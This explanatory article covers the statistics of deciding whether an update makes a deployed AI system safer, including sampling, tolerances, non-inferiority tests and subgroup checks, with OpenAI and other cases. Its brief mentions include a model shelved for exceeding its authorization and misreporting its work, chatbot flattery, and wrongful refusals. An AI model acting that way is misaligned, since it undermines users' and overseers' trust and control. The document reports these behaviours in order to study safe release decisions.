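# Judging whether an update to a deployed AI system makes it safer

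## The update decision and the two inferences behind it

Developers often change AI systems that the public already uses, such as chatbots, coding assistants and customer-service agents. They retrain the underlying model, rewrite the instructions that accompany every conversation, tighten a filter, or send some requests to a different model. An *update* is any such change that can alter how a deployed system behaves. Before an update is released, someone has to judge whether the system will do less harm with it than without it. They usually have to predict this for millions of future conversations from a few hundred or a few thousand test cases.

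The *current version* is the system in use before the update, and its operator can return to it. The *candidate version* is the updated system awaiting a decision. Testers compare the two on a *test sample*, a finite set of prompts or conversations. The decision concerns the *target population*, which includes everyone who will use the candidate, everything they will use it for, and every product it will run in.

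### What an update can change

The most familiar updates change a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In *Pay Only for Disagreement*, Balachandran (2026) lists retraining, fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), quantization (storing the weights at lower precision so that the model costs less to run) and the silent swap, in which a supplier replaces the model behind an unchanged service. But users interact with a whole system, which also determines when to look up documents, what to remember, when to call a larger model and when to pass a case to a person. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) argue in *RADE* that evaluators should judge the whole system.

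Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces weeks of complaints about the company's coding assistant to three changes made in March and April 2026, none of which altered the model's weights. The first lowered the default amount of reasoning. The second was meant to save computation by clearing old reasoning from idle sessions, but a bug then cleared it on every turn. The third was an instruction limiting final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no visible loss from that instruction, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction four days after release. These changes harmed coding quality rather than safety, but a change in instructions can also make a system less safe. In July 2025, a change to code upstream of Grok, the chatbot on X, brought discarded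 instructions back into use. Grok's operators disabled the changed system after 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

Changes to weights spread for a different reason. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) notes that what a model learns may be distributed across its parameters, so training on one task can alter answers on others. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 medical exam questions, then compared its answers with the original's on multiple-choice questions from eleven domains. The update changed 22.1% of the medical answers and 9.9% of all the others, and two-thirds of the changed answers lay outside medicine. Re-running the original model with its inputs batched differently changed only 0.7%. Outside the intended subject, an answer was much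 more likely to change if the original model's top options were nearly tied. Across the medical update and a similar legal one, 50–60% of these near-ties changed, compared with less than 1% of the answers that the original favoured most strongly.

The 1.1-point rise in average accuracy outside medicine hid the fact that 7.7% of those answers switched between right and wrong. In another experiment, Usama and Qadir taught the same model to file science and technology news under Business. Business was always option C in the training examples, so the model learned to favour the letter C, even on questions unrelated to news. Shuffling the options during training cut the changes outside news from 21.8% to 7.9%, which is still far above the noise. These figures come from multiple-choice questions. In open-ended chat, re-batching an unchanged model altered the substance of 11–21% of replies, which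 makes an update's unintended effects much harder to isolate.

An update can also disable a safeguard that nobody edited. Some safety filters read a model's embeddings, its internal numerical representations of text, and developers train these filters on the embeddings of one version of the model. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) warns that after an update such a filter can fail silently while its confidence scores stay high. The paper recommends making filter retraining a mandatory part of every model update.

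### Release, hold, or gather more evidence

The decision-maker can release the candidate, keep the current version, or collect more evidence first. Two OpenAI decisions from autumn 2026 show that the results can be mixed when a company chooses either of the first two options. On 29 October the company updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind free ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering answers. It had withdrawn an update in April 2025 because of excessive flattery. OpenAI released the new version even though it made more factual errors than its predecessor on all six of the company's measures and its score on a set of health questions fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100, as Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reported.

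A month earlier, OpenAI had decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes a statement that the model fell just short on safety. The model gave up less easily on hard tasks, but NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that it did not meet OpenAI's standard for staying within its authorization or for telling users what work it had done. Whether a gain on one measure makes up for a loss on another depends on what the decision-maker agreed to tolerate before testing.

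Developers make most of these decisions. But a business that builds a product on a hosted model also has to decide whether the provider's new version suits its own use, and sometimes it has no choice. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, cite earlier measurements in which the share of GPT-4's generated code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023, with no change of version name. In their own small trial, a database function that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote passed every test one day and failed a security-related test the next. They suspect the provider made an unannounced change, but ordinary randomness could also explain the result, since identical prompts both passed and failed on repeated runs. They advise customers to keep their own tests, grouped by type of risk, and refuse to adopt a version that misses their thresholds. Regulators decide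 which updates need fresh assessment and may accept some that the developer specified in advance.

Releasing a worse version harms users, and how much depends heavily on the task. Abbas and colleagues contrast a badly rewritten meeting note, which the user can fix by hand, with an unauthorized action on a customer's account. Both count the same in an average error rate. Keeping a worse current version also harms users, though less visibly, because nobody reports an injury that an unreleased update would have prevented. Even a safer release can hurt some people. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes research in which users of AI companions grieved when the companion's personality changed.

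Waiting for evidence delays the decision and requires work from *graders*, the people or models that label each reply acceptable or harmful. The usual sources of evidence also have weaknesses. Balachandran points out that fixed test sets become less representative as traffic changes and less useful as they are reused, while experiments on live users expose those users to the version in doubt.

### From the test sample to its setting

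Suppose a company runs an assistant for adult customers. It draws 500 conversations at random from last month's use, has the current version and the candidate update each write the next reply, and sends all the replies to a grader. The grader marks 12 of the current version's replies as harmful and 6 of the candidate's.

A *rate* is a count divided by the number of opportunities, so the harm rates are 2.4% and 1.2%. The candidate did half as much harm on these 500 conversations, which we can say without statistics. But the company cares about conversations it has not seen. *New Report*, from the US standards institute NIST, makes the same distinction for accuracy scores. It separates performance on the questions in a test from performance on the wider universe of similar questions, which has wider uncertainty. Two models can differ significantly on the test questions without differing significantly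 on the wider universe.

The first inference is from the 500 conversations to the setting they came from. The company can make it because it drew a *representative sample*. Every conversation in the setting had an equal chance of selection, so the sample differs from the whole only by chance. A *confidence interval* indicates how large that difference is likely to be. It is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true rate in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the sampling. For small sets of yes/no results, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval, among others. Here, that interval runs from 1.4% to 4.1% for the current version and from 0.6% to 2.6% for the candidate.

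If the 18 harmful replies came from 18 different conversations and the two versions are equally harmful, each harmful reply was as likely to come from one version as from the other, like a coin toss. Eighteen coin tosses split 12 to 6, or more unevenly, about 24% of the time. One version would therefore appear at least twice as harmful as the other in roughly one test out of four, even with no real difference between them.

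Concluding that the update does nothing would be just as wrong. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) defines *statistical power* as the probability that a test will detect a difference that really exists. If the true rates are exactly 2.4% and 1.2%, a comparison of 500 replies from each version reaches the conventional threshold of significance only about 30% of the time, so it will usually miss a real halving of harm. It would miss a doubling from 1.2% to 2.4% just as often. Raising the power to 80% takes roughly 1,900 replies per version, if the two sets of results are independent.

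Published results often omit this uncertainty. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such comparisons, re-analyses a public ranking of models and finds that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models are not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The uncertainty can be estimated for the GPT-6 Luna update. Its score on OpenAI's mental-health test fell by about 3 points, and Infobae gives a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of about 0.97 for the new version. If the older version's error was similar and independent, the interval for the fall runs from about 0.4 to 5.7 points, so the decline is probably real but its size is very uncertain.

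The company should expect about 6 harmful replies from the candidate in the next 500 adult conversations, but anything from 1 to 15 would be unsurprising, because chance affects both the estimated rate and the new conversations. Over a million conversations, the second source of variation almost vanishes, leaving mainly the uncertainty about the rate. The candidate's interval then translates into between 5,500 and 26,000 harmful replies. Compared with the current version, the update could plausibly prevent as many as 31,000 harmful replies or add as many as 5,000. If the update really does halve the rate, every million conversations the current version handles while the company waits will include about 12,000 harmful replies that the update would have prevented.

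All of this assumes that the million conversations resemble last month's. A larger sample from the same service would narrow all these ranges.

### From that setting to everyone else

Now the company wants to put the candidate into a service for teenagers. The 500 conversations were not a sample of teenagers' conversations, so the intervals above do not apply to teenagers. The second inference is that the result also holds in this new setting, and differences between the settings can make it wrong.

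The judgment can be badly wrong. Suppose, using invented figures, that the candidate update is better on most topics but much worse when users ask about dieting, which comes up in 2% of adults' conversations and 30% of teenagers'.

| Harmful replies | Current version | Candidate version |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about dieting | 2.4% | 11% |
| All other conversations | 2.4% | 1.0% |
| Adult service overall | 2.4% | 1.2% |
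| Teenage service overall | 2.4% | 4.0% |

The same update halves harm among adults and raises it by two-thirds among teenagers. The adult test would include about ten conversations on dieting, with perhaps one harmful reply, too few to alarm anyone. Testing 50,000 adult conversations would measure the candidate's rate of harm among adults to within about a tenth of a percentage point, but that rate would still be wrong for the teenage service. Splitting the results by topic might expose the problem if someone thought to look at dieting and if teenagers' conversations about it resemble adults'. But teenagers may phrase things differently or talk for longer, and a reply that is acceptable for an adult may be harmful to a fourteen-year-old.

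Real updates also show the gap between settings. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares an updated GPT-5 with its predecessor on more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations. The share of replies that fell short of OpenAI's standards dropped from 73% to 8%, a reduction of nearly 90%, while OpenAI estimated a 65% reduction in live traffic. For emotional reliance on the chatbot, the test results imply a 94% reduction, compared with about 80% in live traffic. For self-harm, the reduction was smaller on the test (61%) than in live traffic (65%), although the traffic figure also reflects other safeguards that OpenAI added. Results improved in both settings each time, which is reassuring, but there is no fixed ratio between the reduction on the test and the reduction for users.

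OpenAI chose those test conversations for their difficulty and warns that the error rates on them do not represent average traffic. It had good reason not to use a random sample, since it estimates that about one message in 10,000 shows possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 500 randomly chosen messages would most likely contain none.

A single release can reach users in several settings. The October 2026 Luna update went to ChatGPT's free users, subscribers on the cheaper Go plan and people without an account. Plus and Pro subscribers get it only after they use up their message quota, according to Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?*. A sample of free users' conversations, however large, includes none from a subscriber who is hours into a piece of work when the model changes.

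## Deciding before the test what would count as safer

The October 2026 update to GPT-6 Luna made ChatGPT less flattering but also less accurate. People could look at the same test results and disagree about whether the update made it safer, depending on whether they worried more about flattery or wrong medical answers. More testing would not settle the disagreement, so the people responsible for a release have to decide what they will count as harm, and how much of it they will accept, before they see the results.

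### Listing and weighing the harms

A list of harms for a consumer chatbot might include encouraging self-harm, making false medical claims, helping with violence and revealing personal data. It also has to include the harms caused by caution. A chatbot that refuses to discuss doses of medicine will never recommend a dangerous one, but it leaves the parent of a feverish child without an answer. If wrongful refusals and lost help don't count as harms, a system that refuses everything will be judged the safest.

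The *net safety gain* of an update is the reduction in expected harm over the target population, after subtracting the harms that the update adds. To calculate it, take each harm's rate under the current version, subtract its rate under the candidate, multiply by a weight for severity, and add up the results:

net safety gain = sum over all harms of: severity weight × (current rate − candidate rate)

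Here is a calculation with invented figures, for an update that makes a chatbot more cautious.

| Per million conversations | Current version | Candidate version | Severity weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies encouraging self-harm | 50 | 20 | 100 | +3,000 |
| False medical claims | 2,000 | 2,100 | 10 | −1,000 |
| Wrongful refusals | 10,000 | 14,000 | 1 | −4,000 |
| Net safety gain | | | | −2,000 |

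The update removes more than half of the worst replies but is still a net loss overall. With the other weights fixed, it becomes a net gain once a reply encouraging self-harm counts for more than about 167 wrongful refusals. Testing can measure the rates, but someone has to choose that weight. The rates must also be those of the target population, so the total depends on how much each group of people uses the system.

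An update can make things worse for a *subgroup* of users or uses without much change in the average. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026, the model's score on one version of HealthBench, a test made of health conversations, fell by only 0.5 points. But the *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), OpenAI's published summary of the model's safety tests, reports a 10.1% drop on emergency triage, especially on when to ask for more context before referring someone. Testers need to name such subgroups before the test. If they check twenty independent subgroups afterwards, they have a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" change at the usual 5% threshold, even if the update changes nothing.

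Finally, each measure needs a *tolerance*, the largest worsening that the decision-makers will accept. In *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) advise basing it on what the measure means in use, not on the uncertainty around a candidate that somebody already wants to release. With a tolerance of zero, a candidate exactly as good as the current version would fail a strict test about 95% of the time, because no finite sample can rule out a tiny worsening.

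### One weighted total, or nothing protected gets worse

Once the weights are set, the simplest rule is to release any update whose weighted total is positive. This lets a large gain outweigh a small loss, which is often right. For example, few people would keep a chatbot that mishandles suicidal users just to avoid a slight rise in rude replies.

Technology companies face the same choice in A/B tests, which give different versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users. They call a single total an overall evaluation criterion. In *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024) describe how Spotify makes these decisions. They accept that a single total avoids contradictory results, but object that designing one takes long research and agreement across the organisation. They add that a diverse company may need several totals,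 and that experimenters struggle to interpret a complicated formula.

A worse problem for safety is that a total lets one person's gain cancel another person's injury, as when an update helps adults but harms teenagers. A total can also hide severe events. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, warns that a rare catastrophe may barely change an average of scores between 0 and 1, and recommends separate hard limits for such outcomes.

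The alternative to a weighted total is to protect certain measures and reject any update that worsens one of them beyond its tolerance. Nobody then has to decide how many refusals equal one dangerous reply. But a decline in a minor measure can block a major improvement, and the rule doesn't guarantee a net gain. Suppose ten equally weighted measures each have a tolerance of 2 points, and an update raises one by 5 points but lowers the other nine by 1. Every measure stays within its tolerance, yet the average falls by 0.4 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding the weighted total as one more measure that has to pass, which seems right when a decision-maker can defend a set of weights.

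Lonkar combines gains and protections in one rule. Write D for the true change in a measure, the candidate's score minus the comparison version's, with higher scores better. A candidate is acceptable if:

- D ≥ δ on at least one target measure, where δ is the smallest improvement worth having;
- D ≥ −ε on every protected measure, where ε is that measure's tolerance;
- it passes every mandatory yes-or-no check, such as limits on which tools and data it can use.

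A high score can't make up for failing a mandatory check. Lonkar has tested this rule only in simulations, not on a working AI agent, but Spotify uses a similar one. In one example from Schultzberg and colleagues, the goal is to increase minutes of music played, and podcast minutes are protected so that an update can't succeed merely by moving listeners from podcasts to music.

Tolerances add up over successive updates. If each of ten updates lowers a measure by the permitted 2 points, all ten pass but the measure falls by 20 points. On conversations about graphic violence, OpenAI reports that the share of acceptable replies fell from 0.889 in GPT-5.1 Instant to 0.852 in GPT-5.2 Instant and 0.781 in GPT-5.3 Instant, nearly 11 points in two updates. Lonkar therefore compares target measures with the current version but protected measures with a fixed older one. A developer that replaces the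 older reference has to test the new reference against it and add the tolerance for that step to a running total.

### The October 2025 update of ChatGPT

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the new version with the one from 15 August. For thirteen categories of content, an AI grader checked whether each reply contained anything OpenAI's policies disallow. The table shows six of the thirteen categories and a separate test of factual accuracy.

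| Measure | August version | October version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable replies: mental health | 0.273 | 0.926 | +0.653 |
| Acceptable replies: emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.976 | +0.469 |
| Acceptable replies: self-harm instructions | 0.805 | 0.890 | +0.085 |
| Acceptable replies: harassment | 0.653 | 0.706 | +0.053 |
| Acceptable replies: threatening hate | 0.780 | 0.791 | +0.011 |
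| Acceptable replies: extremism | 0.933 | 0.925 | −0.008 |
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | 0.49 | 0.52 | +0.03 |

The update targeted mental health and emotional reliance, and its gains on both would exceed any plausible margin. Scores improved in twelve of the thirteen categories and on all four tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a model into breaking its rules.

Extremism is the exception, with a fall of 0.8 points. That would be a single reply in a set of 120 items, but OpenAI doesn't give the actual number. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (November 2025) reports new figures for the same two versions, and in these the extremism score rose from 0.922 to 0.978. The earlier fall was probably noise or a quirk of the first set of items. The large gains also changed. The August version's score on emotional reliance was 0.688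 in the new figures, up from 0.507, which reduced the apparent improvement from 47 points to 30.

The hallucination rate is the share of questions the model answered falsely in SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions. If the two versions' errors are independent, the 95% interval for the increase runs from about 0.8 to 5.2 points, so the worsening is probably real. Whether it should have stopped the release depends on the tolerance, and OpenAI published none. The update would have failed with a tolerance of 2 points and narrowly passed with one of 5 points, even after allowing for chance, so anyone who picks the tolerance after seeing the table can get either result.

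The table has no row for wrongful refusals. A model that refused every request would score at or near 1.000 in all thirteen categories and would never hallucinate, so these measures alone can't show that an update makes a model safer overall.

When OpenAI announced the update, it claimed a reduction of 65–80% in "responses that fall short of our desired behavior". The range comes from three separate estimates in OpenAI's companion post, which are 65% for mental health, 65% for self-harm and about 80% for emotional reliance. Each is a relative fall in the share of replies that don't fully comply with the company's own written descriptions of good behaviour. The post doesn't give the share of bad replies in live traffic before or after the update, so readers can't convert the percentages into numbers of replies, let alone numbers of people harmed. The claim also doesn't cover extremism or factual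 errors.

According to the same post, clinicians found 39–52% fewer undesired replies from the new model than from GPT-4o, an older model, so these figures don't measure the effect of the October update. The clinicians agreed with one another on 71–77% of ratings, which suggests that what counts as "acceptable" in conversations like these depends partly on who is judging.

### Tests built from past failures

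OpenAI built its test items around cases where its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. Such items make sense for finding out whether a known fault persists, but they favour almost any replacement.

Chance alone can make an update look safer. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of replying harmfully to each of 10,000 prompts. If a tester collects the 1,000 or so prompts on which it failed and puts them to the same model again, it will fail on about 100 of them. An update that changed nothing would therefore appear to have eliminated about 90% of the harm.

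*What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (2026) shows this happening in real data from a benchmark that compares AI performance with and without added "skills". In cases picked because the skill seemed to reduce success, the average loss was 56.2 percentage points on the trials used to pick them, but only 9.9 points on trials held back from the selection. Selection accounted for more than four-fifths of the apparent loss, though the 95% interval for the remaining loss, from 2.7 to 16.8 points, excluded zero.

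Rerunning both versions on the chosen items removes this distortion, and OpenAI did run the August version on the new mental-health and emotional-reliance items. But a second distortion remains. If two versions each fail every time on 10% of all prompts, with no prompt in common, they are equally harmful. Yet on a test made from the old version's failures, the old version would score zero and the new one 100%, because the test contains none of the prompts on which the new version fails.

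Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied a milder form of the problem. They took four language-understanding tests, removed the questions that were easy for one model, and gave the rest to 18 models. Most models had scored 80–90% on one of the tests; after filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%. Scores fell most for models built from the same base as the filtering model, and the models' ranking depended on which model did the filtering. The filtered tests also contained a higher proportion of questions on which human annotators disagreed, so comparisons between models depended heavily on the most contentious answers. OpenAI's difficult mental-health conversations may well have the same weakness, given how often the clinicians disagreed.

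We can't tell from the published figures how much of the October improvement comes from this bias, but the estimated improvements in live traffic suggest that much of it is real. The next update's results are consistent with either explanation. On the same kinds of test, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.1 Instant scored somewhat lower on mental health (0.883) than the October version (0.944) but far higher than the August version (0.251), whose generation of models had produced the failures. OpenAI repeats in its October card that error rates on these items don't represent ordinary traffic, so a score of 0.926 on mental health doesn't mean that ChatGPT mishandles 7.4% of ordinary conversations about it.

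A fairer test would draw its difficult items from the failures of both versions, or from a source that neither version influenced. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026), a study of what goes wrong when customers switch commercial models, used separate data to choose its benchmarks and to measure the models. The researchers first tested three models on 30 random questions from each of eleven benchmarks, asking each question ten times. They chose benchmarks with many questions that at least one model answered correctly on only some tries, then excluded all of this screening data from the main analysis. Developers can still use past failures to check specific repairs, as long as they estimate overall harm from a random sample of ordinary use.

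### Three rules for releasing an update

Even with fair items and a fixed tolerance, the measured change differs from the true change by chance. Zhang and colleagues distinguish three ways to deal with this. Let d be the measured change in a score, s its standard error and ε the tolerance. The multiplier z is about 1.645 for one-sided 95% confidence.

| Rule | Release the candidate if |
|---|---|
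| Point estimate | d ≥ −ε |
| No detected harm | d + z × s ≥ −ε |
| Non-inferiority test | d − z × s ≥ −ε |

The point-estimate rule ignores uncertainty. The *no-detected-harm rule* blocks an update only if even an optimistic reading of the data puts the worsening beyond the tolerance. The *non-inferiority test* passes an update only if a pessimistic reading keeps the worsening within the tolerance. The last two formulas differ by one sign, which determines whether uncertainty makes an update easier or harder to release.

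In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the true change is −0.20, four times the tolerated drop of 0.05, and the standard error is 0.10. The no-detected-harm rule releases this harmful update if the measured change is above about −0.21, which happens with probability 0.558. The non-inferiority test releases it only if the measured change is at least +0.11, which happens with probability 0.00083. The point-estimate rule releases it with probability of about 0.07.

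If the developer runs only a ninth as many test cases, the standard error triples, and the no-detected-harm rule releases the same update about 87% of the time. The release rate under the non-inferiority test rises to only about 1.6%, and it can never exceed 5% for an update whose true worsening is beyond the tolerance. A developer can therefore improve its chances of release under the no-detected-harm rule by testing less, while the non-inferiority test gives it a reason to test more.

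People slip into the no-detected-harm rule whenever they dismiss a worsening as "not significant". GPT-5.3 Instant's share of acceptable replies was 7.1 percentage points lower than the previous version's for graphic violence and 3.9 points lower for violent illicit behaviour. OpenAI noted that these regressions had low statistical significance, but did not say this about a smaller fall of 2.8 points on self-harm. When significance is low, the data are compatible with no change, but they may be equally compatible with a fall twice the measured size. OpenAI did not publish the rule it used to decide on the release, and it had other evidence, including live experiments that showed no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm. In its May 2026 report on GPT-5.5 Instant, it used nearly the same words about the low significance of small regressions on image tests.

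An update can pass a non-inferiority test while being demonstrably worse. The October 2025 rise in hallucinations, for example, would pass with a 5-point tolerance, although the data point to a real increase. Spotify guards against this by also requiring that an update show no significant deterioration on any measure. For safety, that condition makes most sense for measures where even a small confirmed worsening deserves further review. If it applied to every measure, it would cancel out the tolerances whenever a test was large enough to detect trivial changes.

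These calculations all assume a single candidate, chosen before the test. A developer that tries many candidates and keeps the one that scores best will, on average, overestimate that candidate's gain, as *BRIDGE* (2026) explains.

### When every subgroup has to pass

A developer that names 32 subgroups has to run 32 tests, but here it doesn't need to make each test stricter to correct for their number. Statisticians usually make that correction because more tests mean more chances of a false positive.

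Zhang and colleagues give a short proof. Suppose the candidate is too harmful in one subgroup, say teenagers. It can be released only if it passes the non-inferiority test in every subgroup. If the test for teenagers is sound, the candidate passes it at most 5% of the time, and requiring it to pass the other 31 tests as well can't raise its chance of release. The risk of releasing such a candidate therefore stays at or below 5%, however many subgroups there are and however closely their results are related.

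Target measures are different because an update needs to improve only one of them. An update that improves none of five independent targets still has a 23% chance of passing at least one test at the 5% threshold. Schultzberg and colleagues show that dividing the threshold by the number of targets, which here gives 1% each, brings that risk back to 5%.

The no-detected-harm rule gets worse as the number of subgroups grows. Zhang and colleagues simulated a candidate that truly worsened by 0.022 in one subgroup, where the tolerance was 0.02, and improved by 0.08 in all the others. They ran 20,000 trials with 512 test cases per subgroup. The no-detected-harm rule released the candidate in 92.7% of trials with one subgroup and 99.7% with 32, because the rule required stronger evidence of harm in each subgroup to limit false alarms across so many tests. The non-inferiority test released it in 2.6%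 of trials. The harm was deliberately set only 0.002 past the tolerance, and a larger harm would be easier to detect under either rule.

Requiring every subgroup to pass reduces *power*, which here means the chance that an acceptable update passes. The figures below show how often a candidate that was better by 0.01 in every subgroup passed in the same simulations.

| Test cases per subgroup | 1 subgroup | 8 subgroups | 32 subgroups |
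|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 48% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 512 | 96% | 69% | 24% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

An acceptable update that must pass a separate test in each of 32 subgroups can fail any of them by chance. Schultzberg and colleagues calculate that with ten independent protected measures, each tested at 80% power, an acceptable update has less than an 11% chance of passing all ten. To keep 80% power overall with those ten measures and one target, each test needs about 98% power, which takes roughly 2.3 times as many cases per measure. Requiring every test to pass lowers the pass rate less if results in different subgroups tend to rise and fall together. When Zhang and colleagues gave all 32 subgroups the same chance variation, the pass rate with 512 cases per subgroup rose from 24% to 96%.

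Low power also makes a pass weaker evidence that a candidate is safe. The 5% limit applies to the share of harmful candidates that are released, but harmful candidates can make up a much larger share of releases. Suppose a developer tests 100 candidates in 32 subgroups of 512 cases, and 90 of the candidates are harmful in the way simulated above. About two of the 90 would pass, which is within the 5% limit, and so would about two of the ten good candidates. Half of the releases would then be harmful.

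Zhang and colleagues ran experiments on real data that show how severe the loss of power can be. They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, continued the training, and produced candidates by blending the old and new weights. Each of the ten digits was a subgroup with a tolerance of 3 points and only 35–37 test cases. In five runs, the extra training covered only the digits 0 to 4, and accuracy fell from 94.8% to 73.0%, although the blended candidates did about as well as the original. In five more runs, it covered all ten digits and raised average accuracy to 95.9%. The procedure kept the current version in all ten runs.

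The researchers used a conservative formula that assumes almost nothing about how scores vary. With 36 cases, it subtracts about 41 points from the measured change, so a candidate had to improve by about 38 points on every digit to pass. No candidate could improve that much, because the current version was already right more than 90% of the time. Just reducing the subtraction to 3 points would take about 6,660 cases per digit. Methods that take advantage of how rarely two versions disagree can work with far fewer. Still, a developer that wants to protect 32 subgroups with the 2,048 cases each that worked in the simulation needs over 65,000 graded cases, and should find out whether it can afford them before committing to the rule.

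### Who bears the burden of proof

The non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the update, so the current version stays if the evidence is too weak. This is a sensible default for a system that works well, but it can delay a badly needed repair.

In the earlier example, the company's current assistant gave 12 harmful replies in 500 adult conversations and the candidate gave 6, a measured improvement of 1.2 percentage points. If the company treats the two sets of results as independent, on a pessimistic reading the candidate does about 0.2 points more harm than the current version. With a tolerance of 0.1 points, the company would hold back an update that seems to halve harm. If the improvement is real, the update would have prevented about 12,000 harmful replies per million conversations during the delay. Lonkar acknowledges this drawback and leaves system owners to balance missed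 improvements against delay and the expense of testing.

The burden of proof matters only when results are inconclusive. Lonkar separates three outcomes: the data may show that the candidate meets the requirements, show that it fails them, or show neither. His framework keeps the current version in the last two cases, but he wants developers to record which one occurred, since they may need to do more testing after an inconclusive result but need a different candidate if this one is proven worse.

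Using the usual 95% confidence level implies a judgment about how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose that before the test every size of change was equally plausible, and that a wrong release and a wrong delay each cause a fixed loss. The non-inferiority test then minimises expected loss if a wrong release causes 19 times the loss of a wrong delay, because 95% is 19 times 5%. The point-estimate rule does so if the two losses are equal, and the no-detected-harm rule does so if a wrong delay causes 19 times the loss of a wrong release.

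A ratio of about 19 to 1 may be reasonable when the current chatbot is tolerable and the improvement is optional. It is much harder to defend when people already know that the current version does serious harm. The decision-maker can then deliberately adopt the no-detected-harm rule and state the reason for it. This rule reverses the burden of proof, so the candidate replaces the current version unless the data show that the candidate is worse.

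Reversing the burden brings back that rule's weakness, so it needs conditions. The evidence against the current version should come from incidents or ordinary use, because any version would look bad on a test built from its own failures. The developer should commit to a minimum number of test cases, large enough to catch a serious worsening, or it could get the update released by testing less. The strict test should still apply to any severe harm that the update might introduce, because a known fault in one area doesn't justify accepting more risk in another. The decision to reverse the burden has to come before the results, for the same reason that the tolerances do.

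In the October 2025 case, the evidence of harm concerned how ChatGPT replied to people in distress. With the burden of proof reversed, the decline on extremism would not have delayed the update, because it could not be distinguished from chance. But the data do point to an increase in hallucinations, so OpenAI would still have had to judge whether better replies to people in distress were worth about three more false answers per hundred factual questions. Proof that the current version is harmful also doesn't make this candidate the best replacement, because an earlier version or a narrower fix might remove the same harm without the extra errors.

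## Measuring the difference on a small sample

In October 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that studies online harm, compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o, the model it had replaced in ChatGPT. Its researchers gave both models the same 120 prompts about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and substance abuse. They judged 63 of GPT-5's replies (53%) and 52 of GPT-4o's (43%) harmful, according to Landymore's *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds*. According to MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025), the group claimed that GPT-5 gives "significantly more harmful responses".

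The 120 prompts are a small sample of what users might ask on these topics. If the two models had answered separate samples of prompts, the 95% interval for the difference would run from an improvement of about 3 points with GPT-5 to a decline of about 22. But both models answered the same prompts, which can make the comparison more precise.

### Comparing the versions case by case

A *paired comparison* tests both versions on the same cases and analyses the cases where their results differ. A prompt that draws a harmful reply from both models raises both totals but is no evidence about which model is worse. If GPT-4o and GPT-5 are equally harmful, each prompt on which only one of them fails is equally likely to be a failure by either model.

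GPT-5's total is 11 higher, so the prompts on which only GPT-5 failed must outnumber those on which only GPT-4o failed by 11. Landymore gives only the totals, and so does Quinn's *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats*, so the models could have differed on any odd number of prompts from 11 to 115. The last column below gives the chance that the differing prompts would split at least this unevenly if the two models were equally harmful.

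| Prompts on which the models differed | Only GPT-5 harmful | Only GPT-4o harmful | Chance of such a split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 11 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 25 | 18 | 7 | 4.3% |
| 27 | 19 | 8 | 5.2% |
| 61 | 36 | 25 | 20% |
| 115 | 63 | 52 | 35% |

The result reaches the usual 5% threshold only if the models differed on 25 prompts or fewer. In that case, GPT-5 must have failed on at least 45 of the 52 prompts on which GPT-4o failed. That could have happened, since a model often fails on the same prompts as its predecessor. If the two models' failures were unrelated, the models would have differed on about 61 prompts, and pairing the results by prompt would not have made the comparison more precise. Anyone with the prompt-by-prompt results could check the actual number in a few minutes.

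The same 120 prompts were more than enough to detect a larger difference. Quinn reports that GPT-5 encouraged users to continue the conversation in 99% of cases and GPT-4o in only 9%. Even if the two sets of responses are treated as separate samples, the interval for the difference is roughly 85 to 95 points. Whether encouraging users to continue counts as a harm depends on the list of harms the tester drew up beforehand.

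OpenAI, quoted by Landymore, objected that the study didn't reflect the improvements of early October and that it tested GPT-5 through the developer interface, which lacks the ChatGPT app's extra safeguards. These objections bear on whether the result applied to people using ChatGPT in mid-October, but they give no reason to doubt the counts and don't explain why GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o. If the group tested both models through the same interface, both lacked the app's safeguards.

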